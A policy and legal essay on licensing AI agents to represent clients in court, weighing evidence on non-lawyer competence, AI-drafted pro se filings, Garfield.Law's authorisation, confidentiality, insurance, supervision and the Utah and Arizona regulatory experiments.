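Researchers have tested the claim about competence more than any other part of the argument. *Unauthorized Practice* (Engstrom and Knowlton, 2026) reviews nearly a century of studies and concludes that specially trained non-lawyers can provide high-quality help. The review found no randomised trial comparing lawyers with non-lawyers. In most of the studies, clients chose their own representatives, so lawyers may have had the harder cases.

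In the 1990s Herbert Kritzer, a political scientist and law professor, compared lawyers and non-lawyers in four kinds of proceeding in Wisconsin. He watched hearings, analysed the results, and surveyed and interviewed people involved. The results differed by forum:

- **Unemployment benefit appeals:** Lawyers were no more successful overall than non-lawyers.
- **Social Security disability appeals:** Lawyers did slightly but consistently better. The gap between having a representative and having none was much larger.
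- **Labour grievance arbitration:** Specialists, whether or not they were lawyers, seemed to be better advocates than lawyers who did not specialise.
- **Tax appeals:** Lawyers did better. The weaker non-lawyers knew enough about tax, but they seldom appeared there and did not understand the rules of evidence or the formalities of a hearing.

Kritzer concluded that a good representative needs to know the subject, the procedure and the other people who regularly take part. An AI agent could plausibly learn the law and the procedure from documents. It would have more trouble learning about the people, for example that a particular hearing officer dislikes written statements.

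Government statistics show a similar pattern. The table gives the percentage of claimants who succeeded, from figures that Engstrom and Knowlton collected.

| Forum | With a lawyer | With a non-lawyer | Without a representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security hearings, 1983 | 59 | 54.5 | 43.7 |
| Veterans' appeals, as cited by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1985 | 18.3 | 16.6 | 15.2 |
| Veterans' appeals, 2024 | 42.7 | 37.5 | 29.7 |

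Non-lawyers came second each time, and in the 1983 and 2024 figures they were closer to the lawyers than to people who had no help. But these are raw percentages, and a representative who turns away hopeless claims will have a high success rate regardless of skill.

A randomised study avoids that problem. Greiner and Pattanayak offered representation by law students to randomly chosen unemployment claimants. The offer delayed the decision and did not improve the claimants' chances of winning. They randomised only the offer, and some people may turn it down while others may find a representative elsewhere, so they drew no firm conclusion about the effect of actually having one. A second randomised study, run with Jonathan Hennessy in a Massachusetts court, found that tenants with access to representation did better than tenants without it.

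The two experiments suggest that the benefit of representation depends on the forum, and that some of the gaps in the table may reflect who gets a representative. Neither experiment shows whether the representative needs a licence.

The most thorough comparison comes from England and Wales, where solicitors and non-profit advice agencies did the same kinds of publicly funded work in the late 1990s. Moorhead, Paterson and Sherr collected data on 82,705 closed cases, had solicitors grade a selection of the files and sent people posing as clients to test the advice. The non-lawyers got better results and higher grades. Seventy-six percent of their clients rated the service excellent or very good, compared with 70 percent of the solicitors' clients. This study was not randomised either, but its findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that only a lawyer can do such work competently.

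Training and experience in the particular forum therefore seem to matter more than a general licence, at least where procedure is simple. The case for requiring a lawyer is stronger where formal rules of evidence and procedure apply, as they did in the tax appeals Kritzer studied.

### Loyalty and discipline

Outcome studies are less informative about loyalty, but one from Washington, D.C. is useful. Carpenter, Mark and Shanahan studied unemployment appeals in which employers often sent non-lawyers from human-resources firms. Workers without a representative won 47.6 percent of the time against an employer with a lawyer and 67.5 percent against an employer with a non-lawyer. The difference disappeared when the non-lawyer attended the hearing. In many cases the non-lawyer did not attend because the firm had decided to save money.

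That is a failure of loyalty, since the firm put its own costs before its client's case. An AI company that charges a flat subscription faces a similar temptation, because extra computing time or a human check would reduce its profits. The company might do as well as the best lawyers when it made the effort, and still put less effort into some customers' cases than those cases needed.

A lawyer who behaved like this would risk discipline, but there is little evidence that the public needs this protection from non-lawyers. Rhode and Ricca's *Protecting the Profession or the Public?* (2014), which also draws on more than 100 court decisions, reports that lawyers complain more than consumers do and that most officials see few serious injuries.

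Critics take this as a sign that the bar is protecting its own income. But injured clients may also not complain. Someone who loses a benefits claim may never learn that a better representative would have won it, and someone who has been deported would have trouble complaining to a state bar. The number of injuries under a ban also doesn't show how many there would be without one.

Still, bar associations have had many chances to produce evidence of harm. In 1957 the Supreme Court of Colorado heard that most people in the state had been using non-lawyers to prepare property documents for at least 50 years. The local bar wanted to stop estate agents from doing this work, but could not name anybody who had been harmed.

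The premise about licences is therefore strongest on discipline. When a representative is licensed, the client has somebody to complain to and a regulator can revoke the licence, even if a licence is little indication of who is better at an unemployment appeal.

### The AI agent compared with a company officer

An AI agent is harder to discipline than a lay officer. Nobody can disbar a company director, but a judge can order him to pay costs, as the Singapore judge warned Kumarandy Alaguraj after he cited fictitious cases. A director also usually wants the company to survive. Any penalty for what software does has to fall on its user or supplier.

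Clients who use a chatbot instead of a lawyer lose other protections besides confidentiality. Escher and colleagues note that a chatbot owes them no lawyer's duty of loyalty, and that they generally cannot sue a non-lawyer for legal malpractice, because malpractice liability rests on a duty that arises from the lawyer-client relationship.

These gaps are in contracts and regulation and have little to do with the technology. A supplier could buy insurance, promise confidentiality and accept liability for mistakes. The premise therefore describes AI agents as companies now sell them, and it would be less true of a supplier that had to do these things before its agent could represent anyone.

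The AI agent may well be more competent than the officer. Unikowsky's experiment suggests that a 2025 model could answer appeal judges' questions better than most company directors would. But lawyers who reviewed chatbot conversations for UPLBench found that the chatbots often failed to ask for important facts. A director has the advantage of knowing such facts first-hand, having been there when the company paid for the wheels.

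### How people fare when they litigate with AI

Two 2026 studies of American federal courts come closest to testing AI on real disputes. Both cover self-represented people, some of whom used AI to write papers they filed themselves, and neither includes an AI agent representing anyone.

#### More cases, and more AI writing

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For about two decades, roughly 11 percent involved a self-represented party. The share reached 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. There were 41,490 such cases that year, compared with an average of 23,210 a year before 2023. The growth was mostly in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, with almost none in patent and securities cases.

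Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, counted only plaintiffs and found a similar increase, from 11.33 percent before ChatGPT's release to 16.94 percent after. Cases brought by lawyers hardly fell, so most of the new cases seem to add to those cases rather than replace them. Some people may still have dropped their lawyers while others hired one.

Both studies also looked for AI writing. Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector on 1,600 randomly chosen complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The detector flagged 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. The sample included complaints written by lawyers, so the 18 percent does not describe self-represented people alone, although Kalish presents it that way.

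Cohen-Sasson looked only at self-represented plaintiffs, using 12,842 complaints about civil rights and other federal statutes. Cohen-Sasson flagged complaints that scored highly on a combination of even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that AI models tend to overuse. Some complaints written before ChatGPT existed were also flagged. Among complaints that did not use a standard court form, the flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release.

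#### Whether the cases succeed

The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.40 in the others, but they did worse in court. Judges dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the rest, and more of the flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered. Plaintiffs also won less often in flagged cases, 6.4 percent of the time compared with 8.4 percent, but only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment, too few to show a real difference.

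Shah and Levy, by contrast, found little change in how self-represented cases end. Among cases that finished within 180 days, dismissals by a judge rose from about 60 to 63 percent, settlements rose from 20 to 23 percent, and losses fell from 19 to 13 percent. Wins stayed below 1 percent.

These results are compatible. Flagged complaints made up about a sixth of the finished cases that Cohen-Sasson compared. If a sixth of all cases have a dismissal rate 7.5 percentage points higher than the rest, the overall rate rises by only about one point, which would be easy to miss in Shah and Levy's totals.

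#### What caused the changes

Neither study can show that AI caused the extra cases or extra dismissals, and both say so. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there was no comparison group without it. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* proposes other causes for the rise in cases. Household debt was growing, and the federal government cut back its enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025, which may have left people to sue for themselves.

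Debt is a weak explanation because people who fall behind on their bills are usually defendants. Shah and Levy found that cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896, while those with only a self-represented plaintiff nearly doubled. Weaker enforcement is a better explanation, but only for 2025, and the number of cases was already well above its old average in fiscal 2024.

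Georgetown Law also distrusts AI detectors, which is generally reasonable because they can mistake human writing for a machine's. The detector in this study, though, flagged only one of 800 complaints from before 2023, so false alarms cannot explain much of the later increase. AI probably accounts for a good part of the growth in cases, but nobody has shown how much.

The higher dismissal rate is harder to interpret. AI may have written bad complaints for people with good claims. It may also have encouraged people with hopeless claims to sue, as Nippon Life says ChatGPT did with Graciela Dela Torre. Or the people who turn to AI may have had weaker cases from the start. The flagged complaints came more often from people who had not appeared in the data before, 79.4 percent against 70.2 percent, so habitual litigants did not file most of them.

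These explanations call for different remedies. Better software could fix bad drafting, but encouraging hopeless claims is a failure of advice that better drafting could make worse. Researchers could learn more by offering an AI agent to randomly chosen litigants, much as Greiner and Pattanayak offered help from law students.

### Access to justice

The strongest objection to a ban is that most people would not otherwise have a lawyer. According to Engstrom and Knowlton, only about a quarter of American civil cases have lawyers on both sides. Even fairly inexperienced lawyers charge around $300 an hour, so 16 hours of work would cost as much as Harbor Cycles' entire $4,800 claim. Many people who are sued do nothing and lose by default. An audit of 100 debt-collection cases in one county found that 15 had serious errors that should have prevented a default judgment.

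Engstrom and Knowlton argue that help from a non-lawyer should be compared with no help at all. They point out that people may legally buy a cheap Mitsubishi Mirage even though it has a much higher death rate than a Mercedes E-Class. The comparison is good, but most states also require drivers to insure against the harm they do to others. Picking a cheap AI agent likewise affects the opponent and the court.

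The evidence also favours trained people more than it favours AI. Engstrom and Knowlton report that every study they found comparing non-lawyer representatives with no representative favoured having one. The federal court studies found no such advantage for AI. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes Levy as saying that it is still "very, very, very rare" for a self-represented litigant to win, so it is unclear whether people have gained any real access to justice.

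Levy may be a little too pessimistic. Settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, so hundreds more people may be getting something each quarter, even if the chance of success in each case has hardly changed. Nobody knows how much they received. Cohen-Sasson adds that being heard has some value even to people who lose.

However, the newcomers do not seem to be mainly the poorest litigants. The share of self-represented plaintiffs whose court fees were waived fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent after ChatGPT's release. Their claims are no less deserving for that, since many people with too much money to qualify for a fee waiver still can't afford a lawyer.

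The access argument is simpler for companies, because a company that can't pay a lawyer can't appeal, even if a chatbot drafts the filings.

### Professional self-interest and the costs to others

Lawyers gain from keeping competitors out, which is a reason to examine their arguments closely. In August 2024 the Texas Supreme Court was ready to let trained paraprofessionals help low-income people with certain legal matters, but it put the plan on hold after fierce objections about quality. The president of the Florida Bar has asked for "clear and compelling empirical data" before any relaxation of the rules, but such data is hard to collect while the work remains illegal.

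This complaint about the burden of proof is fair when applied to human non-lawyers, but AI companies have less excuse for not meeting that burden. They can run an agent through thousands of closed cases and have lawyers grade the results without putting any client at risk. They also hold most of the records of their products' errors. It is reasonable to expect them to show that an agent works before a court lets it represent anyone.

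People who represent themselves act in their own interest, but they also create work for others. Shah and Levy measured this work by counting docket entries, the court's record of each filing, order and hearing. They found that entries per court in the first 180 days of self-represented cases were 158 percent higher in the second quarter of 2025 than in the years before ChatGPT. Part of the increase came from a larger number of cases, but entries per case also rose, from 16.9 to 23.3. The cases took no longer to finish. Congress controls the number of federal judges, and current guidance forbids those judges to draft opinions with AI, so the courts have few ways to keep up if the growth continues.

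Lawyers are also adding to the load. Entries in cases where both sides had lawyers rose from 18.2 to 22.5, possibly because lawyers use AI too. Georgetown Law points out that companies that sue consumers in bulk can use the same technology. A rule aimed only at people without lawyers would not address either source of added work.

The larger difficulty is that almost all of this evidence comes from people representing themselves, who could still file whatever a chatbot wrote even if AI representatives were banned. Limits on the number of motions and penalties for false citations would protect opponents and courts better than a ban, because they apply to everyone who files.

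Penalties have limits too. Strom reports that American courts fined at least 24 self-represented litigants for misusing AI between mid-2023 and March 2026, but a fine achieves little against someone with no money. A supplier could pay, and could also change the software to prevent the same mistake from recurring. If the supplier had to put its name on the filings, a judge would know whom to hold responsible. The costs to opponents therefore partly support letting AI agents appear openly, on conditions.

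### Which licence the conclusion requires

The conclusion depends on what "licence" means. If it means admission to the bar, no software can qualify, so the argument leads to a complete ban. The evidence does not support a complete ban in simple proceedings, where trained non-lawyers have often done about as well as lawyers.

The argument for requiring a licence is much stronger if "licence" can also mean permission for one kind of work, granted to a supplier that has tested its agent and accepts responsibility for it. AI agents are not subject to the professional discipline and duties of loyalty that protect a client, and nobody has yet shown that they improve people's results in court. Those are good reasons to require permission before they represent anyone.

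An appeal would be a poor place to start allowing AI agents to represent parties, because lawyers have their clearest advantage in formal procedure. A small claims hearing over undelivered wheels is more like the unemployment appeals in which Kritzer found that lawyers had no advantage.

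## What a licence for an AI representative would have to secure

People who hire a licensed lawyer get protections as well as legal knowledge. The lawyer has passed an examination, must keep her clients' secrets and may not work for the other side. She must be truthful with the court and sign papers in her own name. She often carries insurance, and a regulator can stop her from practising. A company that wanted its AI agent to represent people would have to provide these protections in some other way. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which licenses solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, had to consider how when it authorised a law firm whose services come from an AI system in May 2025.

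### Garfield's licence and its first win in court

The firm, Garfield.Law, pursues small claims for businesses that are owed up to £10,000. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, a user uploads the unpaid invoice and any contract. The system checks whether the claim is within the legal time limit and whether the debtor is solvent, then drafts a polite reminder for £2 or a formal demand for £7.50. If the debtor still doesn't pay, the system can issue a claim, respond to the defence and assemble the papers for trial. The user must approve every step, and Garfield discloses in its letters that it is an AI system.

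Authorisation took eight months. The SRA looked at how the firm would check its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system is not allowed to suggest case law, because AI models invent citations. Named solicitors are responsible for everything it produces, and the firm must carry insurance. Young began by checking the documents in live claims himself and planned to check only a sample once he trusted the results.

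Garfield's website said it would not give legal advice on the merits of a case, as Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* notes. Yet the system advises users on whether they have a claim. The firm presumably means it checks deadlines and paperwork without predicting who will win, but a plumber chasing an unpaid invoice could easily miss the distinction.

In mid-2026 Garfield won its first court case. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, was owed £7,000 by a hospitality business. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that she used the AI to produce the demand letter, the written claim, a response to the defendant's counterclaim, four witness statements and the bundle of documents for trial. She decided not to argue the case herself, so Young asked a set of barristers' chambers for names. She chose Dominic Li, who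 represented her at a three-hour hearing. The judge awarded her the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim.

So a human did the advocacy, which Ohio's small claims statute forbids Ruth Keller to do for Harbor Cycles. Li, a barrister, called this work "a fundamentally human exercise". The defendant had a barrister too, and the court has not published its judgment, according to the Law Gazette, so outsiders can't tell how much the AI's papers contributed. Garfield reports that users have started more than 600 claims and that it has recovered or resolved more than £500,000, but these figures don't show how many users lost or gave up.

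But Young makes a fair point about access. Taquidir could not afford lawyers for the whole case, and without the software she would probably have written off the debt.

### Competence, and a model that changes after its test

A lawyer usually takes one broad examination early in her career, and her licence then covers almost every kind of case. This works tolerably for people, because someone who can pass can probably also learn an unfamiliar field and recognise when a case is beyond her ability. It works less well for software. Researchers announced in 2023 that a chatbot could pass the bar exam, although Escher and colleagues note that others have contested the researchers' methods and conclusions. Yet chatbots in UPLBench often failed to ask users for important facts.

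Unikowsky's mock argument was a demonstration rather than a test. A useful test would be narrower and closer to the daily work. For small claims, a regulator could give the agent several hundred closed cases with some facts missing and have actors play the clients, so that the agent would have to ask for the missing facts. In some cases the right advice would be not to sue. Lawyers would grade the results without knowing whether a person or a program had produced them, much as solicitors graded files in the English study of advice agencies.

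Suppose Harbor Cycles' software firm passes this test in January, and in March the developer of the underlying model replaces it with a new version. The January result may no longer be a good guide to how the software behaves, because UPLBench showed that two models from the same company can give legal advice at very different rates.

A regulator should match the testing it requires to the size of each change to the system. The firm would test every update on a standard set of cases before releasing it, and have the system examined again when it replaced the underlying model. It would also keep the old version ready and record which version had handled each claim. This would be better than freezing the approved version, which would leave customers with its known faults and outdated law, or requiring a full examination after every change, which would discourage small repairs.

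Retesting software is much cheaper than retesting a lawyer, so this burden seems reasonable. The harder problem is that a firm running the same test cases every week will end up tuning its agent to them, perhaps without meaning to. The regulator would need a steady supply of cases the firm had never seen.

### Confidentiality

A lawyer's duty of confidentiality forbids disclosing what a client tells them, and privilege lets the client refuse to hand it over when an opponent or prosecutor demands it. A software firm can promise confidentiality in its contract and agree not to train models on what clients tell it, but it can't promise privilege, which depends on courts and legislatures.

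American courts have begun to rule on this. Littler's *Litigating in the Age of AI* (2026) discusses *United States v. Heppner*, in which a federal court in New York held in February 2026 that a criminal defendant's exchanges with a public AI tool were not privileged. Two approaches to the question have emerged, so another court might disagree. If Keller tells her AI agent that she would settle for $3,000, the wheel supplier might be able to demand that message in a lawsuit and offer her exactly that amount.

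A human lawyer who uses AI can also put a client's secrets at risk. In *Munir*, an English immigration tribunal warned that lawyers who upload confidential documents to open-source AI tools should be referred to the data protection regulator (Slaughter and May, *First court case win for AI powered law firm*). In October 2026 the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, advised that firms may sometimes need a client's consent to use AI at all (Rose 2026, *Law Society*).

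A licence for AI representatives would therefore need a change in the law so that privilege covers what clients tell the agent. Otherwise, clients would have to choose between telling the agent awkward facts and keeping those facts from their opponents.

### Loyalty, and one model on both sides

Suppose the wheel supplier subscribes to the same AI agent as Harbor Cycles. A lawyer could not represent both companies in the same lawsuit, but two lawyers who studied at the same university could represent one each.

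If the agent runs separately for each customer and shares no memory, it is more like the two lawyers, because the copy working for Harbor Cycles doesn't know what the supplier told the other copy. But one software firm holds both companies' files and earns money from both. The firm could set the agent to prefer quick settlements, which use less computing time, and neither customer would know.

Using the same model for both sides also creates problems that separate files can't fix. In an adversarial hearing, each side is supposed to catch the other's mistakes. If the model tends to overlook a particular defence, it will probably overlook it for both companies, and the magistrate may never hear it. Each side can also use its own copy to rehearse against the other. Keller could instruct her copy to play a supplier who wants to avoid a hearing, offer it a range of figures and see which ones it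 accepts. She would not learn the supplier's real limit, but her estimate might be uncomfortably close.

A ban on opposing sides using the same model would be impractical, because only a few developers make the best models and a client might not know which one a product uses. A ban on one software firm serving both sides would be easier to enforce. The firm could check the parties' names before accepting a dispute, as law firms do, and refuse the second customer. The SRA wanted Garfield to have safeguards of this general kind. If both sides use the same model through different firms, they should at least disclose it, so the judge knows that agreement between them may not be independent.

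### The duty to the court, and whose name is on the papers

A lawyer may not knowingly mislead a judge, but it is unclear how "knowingly" would apply to software. A licence could instead require the agent to find every cited case in an official database before filing, and to trace every factual claim to a document or to something the client said. If Keller asked the agent to change the date on her cancellation email, it would have to refuse. If the firm later discovered a false filing, it would have to inform the court.

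Garfield's ban on case law is a crude version of such a check. It works for claims over unpaid invoices, where the law is seldom in doubt, but an agent bound by it could not write Harbor Cycles' appeal.

At present, English courts and regulators hold people responsible for false papers. In *Cork v Smith*, the law firm Pinsent Masons gave the High Court a false account of a court rule. A junior associate had relied on AI, and when the judge questioned the text, the firm used AI again to explain away the non-existent rule. Clarkslegal reports that the senior lawyers did not know AI had been used but had supervised the junior badly. Nobody had checked the rule, although the AI tool had prompted them to. The judge publicly admonished the firm, and it reported itself to the SRA.

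Rose (2026) reports in *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* that a foreign lawyer registered in England lost his right to practise after citing AI-generated material while defending himself before a disciplinary tribunal. Unlike him, an AI agent has no reputation or livelihood to lose, so the duty to the court has to belong to somebody who does.

Whoever is responsible for an AI agent must be easy to find. An American lawyer's signature often comes with a bar number, which a judge can look up. An AI agent's filings could carry a number that identifies the company, the product and the version. The opponent would then know whom to complain to, and a clerk who saw the same strange mistake in ten cases could tell whether it came from the same source. Arizona already keeps a public directory of the unconventional law firms it licenses. The Arizona Supreme Court's *ABS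 Committee Annual Report to Supreme Court for 2024* (2025) says that each firm must give the public an email address, phone number or postal address.

### Insurance for a repeated mistake

Law firms insure against their mistakes, but an AI agent's mistakes follow a different pattern, because one fault can harm many people in the same way. In a hypothetical case, one company's agent handles 200,000 small claims a year, and a fault makes it miscount a certain kind of deadline. If the fault affects 0.5 percent of the claims, it harms 1,000 people.

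A thousand lawyers with 200 claims each and the same error rate would also harm about 1,000 people. But they would make different mistakes at different times, so insurers would make separate, modest payments. If the agent's victims lose $2,000 each, the company would owe $2 million at once, and a policy with a $1 million limit would cover only half. A regulator should therefore set the minimum cover by the number of claims an agent handles, rather than use the same figure for every firm.

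Because the mistake was repeated, the company can search its records, find all 1,000 people and warn those who still have time to appeal. Nobody could do that for the clients of a thousand careless lawyers. A licence should require the company to carry out this search, because a company that expects to pay compensation has a reason not to look.

### Discipline, and an agent that thousands of people rely on

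When a regulator suspends a lawyer, other lawyers can take over her cases. If it suspended an agent with tens of thousands of open claims, there would not be enough lawyers to take them over, and most of the clients could not afford one. Some clients would have a hearing the next morning. The company providing the agent would know this, and might reasonably conclude that the regulator would never suspend it.

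Regulators need penalties they can use in practice. They could stop the agent from taking new clients, order the company to go back to an earlier version, or switch off one function, such as filing, while leaving the others running. Courts could also extend the deadlines of everyone affected. These extensions may matter most, because they take little effort and prevent losses that money can't easily repair.

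A total suspension would still be necessary if the company itself were dishonest. The regulator could prepare for this by requiring the company to keep each client's file in a form that a lawyer or rival agent can read and to set aside money for transferring the files. The regulator should fine and ban managers as well as the company.

### Who could hold the licence

A regulator could attach the licence to the AI model, the product that clients use, the company that sells it or a lawyer who supervises it.

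| Holder | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One test could cover many products | The same model behaves differently with other instructions and tools |
| Product | The regulator tests what clients actually use | A product cannot pay compensation |
| Company | It can insure, pay and lose its business | A well-run company can still sell a poor agent |
| Supervising lawyer | She already owes duties to clients and courts | She cannot read everything the agent writes |

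Garfield's licence belongs to the company, and named solicitors are accountable for its work. Soon after Garfield started, a dispute about human staff made it uncertain how far those solicitors may delegate the work.

#### What solicitors may delegate

The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys used another firm to sue two people, Mazur and Stuart, for unpaid fees. The second firm issued the claim online, and Peter Middleton signed it. Taylor Wessing's *Who can do what in litigation* (2026) recounts that Middleton had no practising certificate, so the defendants objected that he was conducting litigation unlawfully. A High Court judge held that unlicensed staff may assist a solicitor with litigation but may not conduct it, even under supervision. Conducting litigation without authorisation is a crime in England.

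The Court of Appeal reversed this on 31 March in *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026). Solicitors had delegated work to unqualified clerks since at least the nineteenth century, and the judges held that Parliament had not meant to end the practice. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, the person who "carries on" litigation is the one who directs it and takes responsibility for it. An unlicensed employee may do any of the tasks if an authorised person properly supervises the work and remains responsible for it. The supervisor must approve some work in advance, but for routine work, regular meetings and checks of a sample may be enough.

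The court's summary does not mention AI, but Sir Colin Birss, who wrote the judgment, had earlier praised technology like Garfield's for its value to access to justice. The court's reasoning fits Garfield well. If a solicitor may delegate routine debt claims to a clerk and read a sample, it is hard to see why she may not delegate them to tested software. The decision also supports Young's plan to move from full checks to sampling.

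It offers much less to an AI company without a lawyer. People who represent themselves have a right to conduct their own litigation, but the Court of Appeal confirmed that they cannot delegate it to an unauthorised third party. Someone in Keller's position in England, suing in her own name, could use an AI agent as a tool but could not hand the case to the firm that supplies it. A court would have to decide whether the firm had done only mechanical tasks or had taken responsibility for the case.

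England leaves unlicensed companies more room outside the courtroom than most American states do. The parties in *Mazur* largely agreed that giving legal advice, writing to the other side and gathering evidence probably do not count as conducting litigation. Nobody argued the opposite, so a later court could decide differently.

#### How much supervision is enough

A supervisor in name only would defeat the purpose. According to LexisNexis' *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* (2026), Lady Justice Andrews, another of the *Mazur* judges, cautioned that an offence is still possible where an unauthorised person is really running the case.

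A lawyer who sampled 2 percent of the invented agent's 200,000 claims would read 4,000 files a year, which would take 1,000 hours at 15 minutes each. A fault that affects 0.5 percent of all claims would appear in about 20 of those files, and she would have a good chance of noticing it if she knew what to look for. But she would probably never see a mistake that harmed only one client, and the deadline might pass before she reached any of the 20.

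Sampling therefore suits software better than people, because software repeats its behaviour, but it still depends on an alert reader. The SRA issued a warning about AI in August 2026, and the headline of Cox's *'Shocked it has taken them so long'* (2026) suggests that some specialists thought it overdue. Three months later, Legal Futures' *Competence in an AI world* (2026) complained that neither the SRA nor the barristers' regulator offered a practical way to assess whether a lawyer's oversight of AI was effective.

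Licensing the product, the company or a person alone would not be enough. The most sensible arrangement would be to test the product, license the company and make a named person responsible for supervision. That person need not always be a lawyer, since many limited licences are already open to non-lawyers. A model developer that only supplies the underlying technology would not need a licence, but it would have to warn the company before changing the model.

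### What happened in Utah and Arizona

Two American states have licensed companies that break the traditional rules, though most of the work they do involves lawyers.

Utah's Supreme Court opened a "regulatory sandbox" in 2020, an experiment in which approved companies may have owners or staff who are not lawyers. Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2025), in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox*, counted 51 authorised companies by January 2024. They had provided 76,216 services and drawn 14 complaints, nine of them about harm such as a wrong legal result or an unnecessary purchase. That is one complaint for about every 5,400 services. (The evaluation also gives a rate of one in 4,011, which does not match its own count.)

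These numbers are encouraging, but they include only the complaints that reached the regulator. The regulator had also audited three companies and found no substantial harm. Nobody collects comparable figures for ordinary law firms, so there is no way to tell whether the sandbox did better or worse.

The results are even less informative about AI agents. Lawyers, their staff, or form-filling software with a lawyer involved provided about four-fifths of the services, and a lawyer had some involvement in the rest. Utah approved only one company in its "high innovation" category, and that company withdrew without serving anybody. The evaluators work for IAALS, a University of Denver research institute that designed the model on which Utah largely based its sandbox, so they were partly assessing their own institute's idea. The pilot runs until 2027, when the court will decide what to do next.

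Arizona went further in 2021 and let people who are not lawyers own law firms. The number of licensed firms grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 by April 2025. Stanford researchers reviewing public disciplinary records found little sign of harm to consumers. *The Arizona Republic* instead interviewed clients and read court files, and found a good deal of harm. LawNext's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026) reports that clients, prosecutors and others had accused more than a dozen firms of harming clients or breaking consumer protection laws. Some firms allegedly made illegal automated calls. Only two firms had been disciplined, both mildly.

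Both accounts may be right, since a few firms can commit serious abuses while the overall rate of formal complaints stays low. Natalie Knowlton, one of the Stanford researchers, objected that nobody had shown these firms to be worse than traditional ones. That is true, but the newspaper's findings about oversight are troubling even without that comparison. Several members of the committee that advises on licences also earned money advising applicants. Chief Justice Ann Timmer said it was "unrealistic to think that we can monitor people all the time".

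Software is easier to monitor than people because it can record everything it does. A regulator still needs staff who read the records and don't also work for the companies it regulates.

At least half of Arizona's firms also did business in other states, and some worked mainly as call centres that passed cases to other lawyers. In March 2026 the Arizona Supreme Court tightened the rules in its order *Amending Arizona Code of Judicial Administration Section § 7-209* (2026). Firms must now provide legal services themselves and serve at least some people in Arizona, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026). An AI company could operate across state lines even more easily. If one state set low requirements for a licence, its neighbours would have to decide quickly whether to honour it.

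### Prosecute, certify or leave it to consumer law

Escher and colleagues want the authorities to use existing laws on unauthorised practice and consumer protection rather than rely on a new licence. They argue that bar authorities "need not wait for new rules", because UPLBench shows chatbots doing what courts have already forbidden people to do. They also suggest that the legal profession could bring chatbots under its control by setting standards for evaluation and certification.

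Prosecution would put pressure on companies that now face few consequences for bad advice. But a UPL case can only stop the service or punish the company. The main attraction of certification is that it would give a careful company a way to prove that its agent deserves to continue. Escher and colleagues cite several certification proposals, including one from a group of experts at the National Center for State Courts that would exempt approved systems from UPL laws. Certification could easily favour large companies, which can afford repeated tests and may even help to write them.

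Maya Markovich, who directs the Justice Technology Association, a trade body, would mostly do without either. In *From UPL to consumer protection, a framework for tech-enabled legal services* (Markovich, 2026), she argues that regulators should stop asking whether software practises law and ask instead whether it misleads or harms its users. Laws against fraud, negligence and false advertising would cover those cases. She would keep UPL rules for people who represent others in court, so her proposal applies more to advice and drafting than to an AI agent that appears for a client.

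Her main example is DoNotPay, the company that wanted its software to argue before the Supreme Court. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, accused it of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled in 2024. The FTC's order required it to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, and bars it from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

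Commissioner Andrew Ferguson supported the settlement but said he was not endorsing the State Bar of California's view that DoNotPay had practised law without a licence. He doubted that aggressive enforcement of the "lawyers' monopoly" would serve the public if a company built a system that gave accurate legal advice. Markovich takes this as a sign that the FTC is moving towards regulation based on harm. The statement was one commissioner's opinion, although Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman.

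Although the order is a good remedy for false advertising, it is a poor substitute for a licence. It came only after customers had paid for the product. It would not have applied to a company that promised little and performed badly, and it did nothing about confidentiality, conflicts of interest or costs to opponents. A corrected advertisement would do little for someone who lost a home because of a missed deadline. Negligence law could help that person more, but only after a lawsuit, and they would probably need a lawyer to bring it.

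In an earlier article, *Scaling Justice*, Markovich (2025) argued that regulators should have to prove with data that legal technology causes harm before restricting it. She warned that AI changes so fast that any rule would be based on last year's product. This is a sound objection to rules that describe a particular technology, but not to a test that a company must repeat whenever its agent changes. Regulators would also struggle to meet the demand for data, because they have no right to see the company records they would need to prove a pattern of errors.

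The same article quotes the lawyer Damien Riehl, who asks why regulators would prosecute small legal technology companies when people put legal questions to the big general-purpose chatbots every day. It would be unfair to punish a firm like Keller's supplier for selling what ChatGPT also does, but regulators could avoid that unfairness by restricting both.

Everyone in this argument has something to gain. The Justice Technology Association speaks for companies that want to sell legal help without UPL restrictions, and the 2025 article also lists the chief executive of one such company, Courtroom5, as a contributor. Thomson Reuters, which published both of Markovich's articles, sells AI tools to lawyers. Lawyers who call for prosecution are protecting their fees, and an established firm such as Garfield benefits if later rivals must go through the same eight months of checks. These interests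 are a good reason to prefer rules that produce public evidence, though they don't make anyone's arguments wrong.

Some states are trying a cautious middle course. In 2025 Colorado published a non-prosecution policy for AI tools meant to widen access to justice. Its guiding principles include clear information about the service's limits and the involvement of a lawyer somewhere in the process. Utah, Washington and Minnesota have considered similar policies. IAALS has proposed that states move more slowly, starting with experiments and consumer protection, collecting data, and deciding later whether to regulate.

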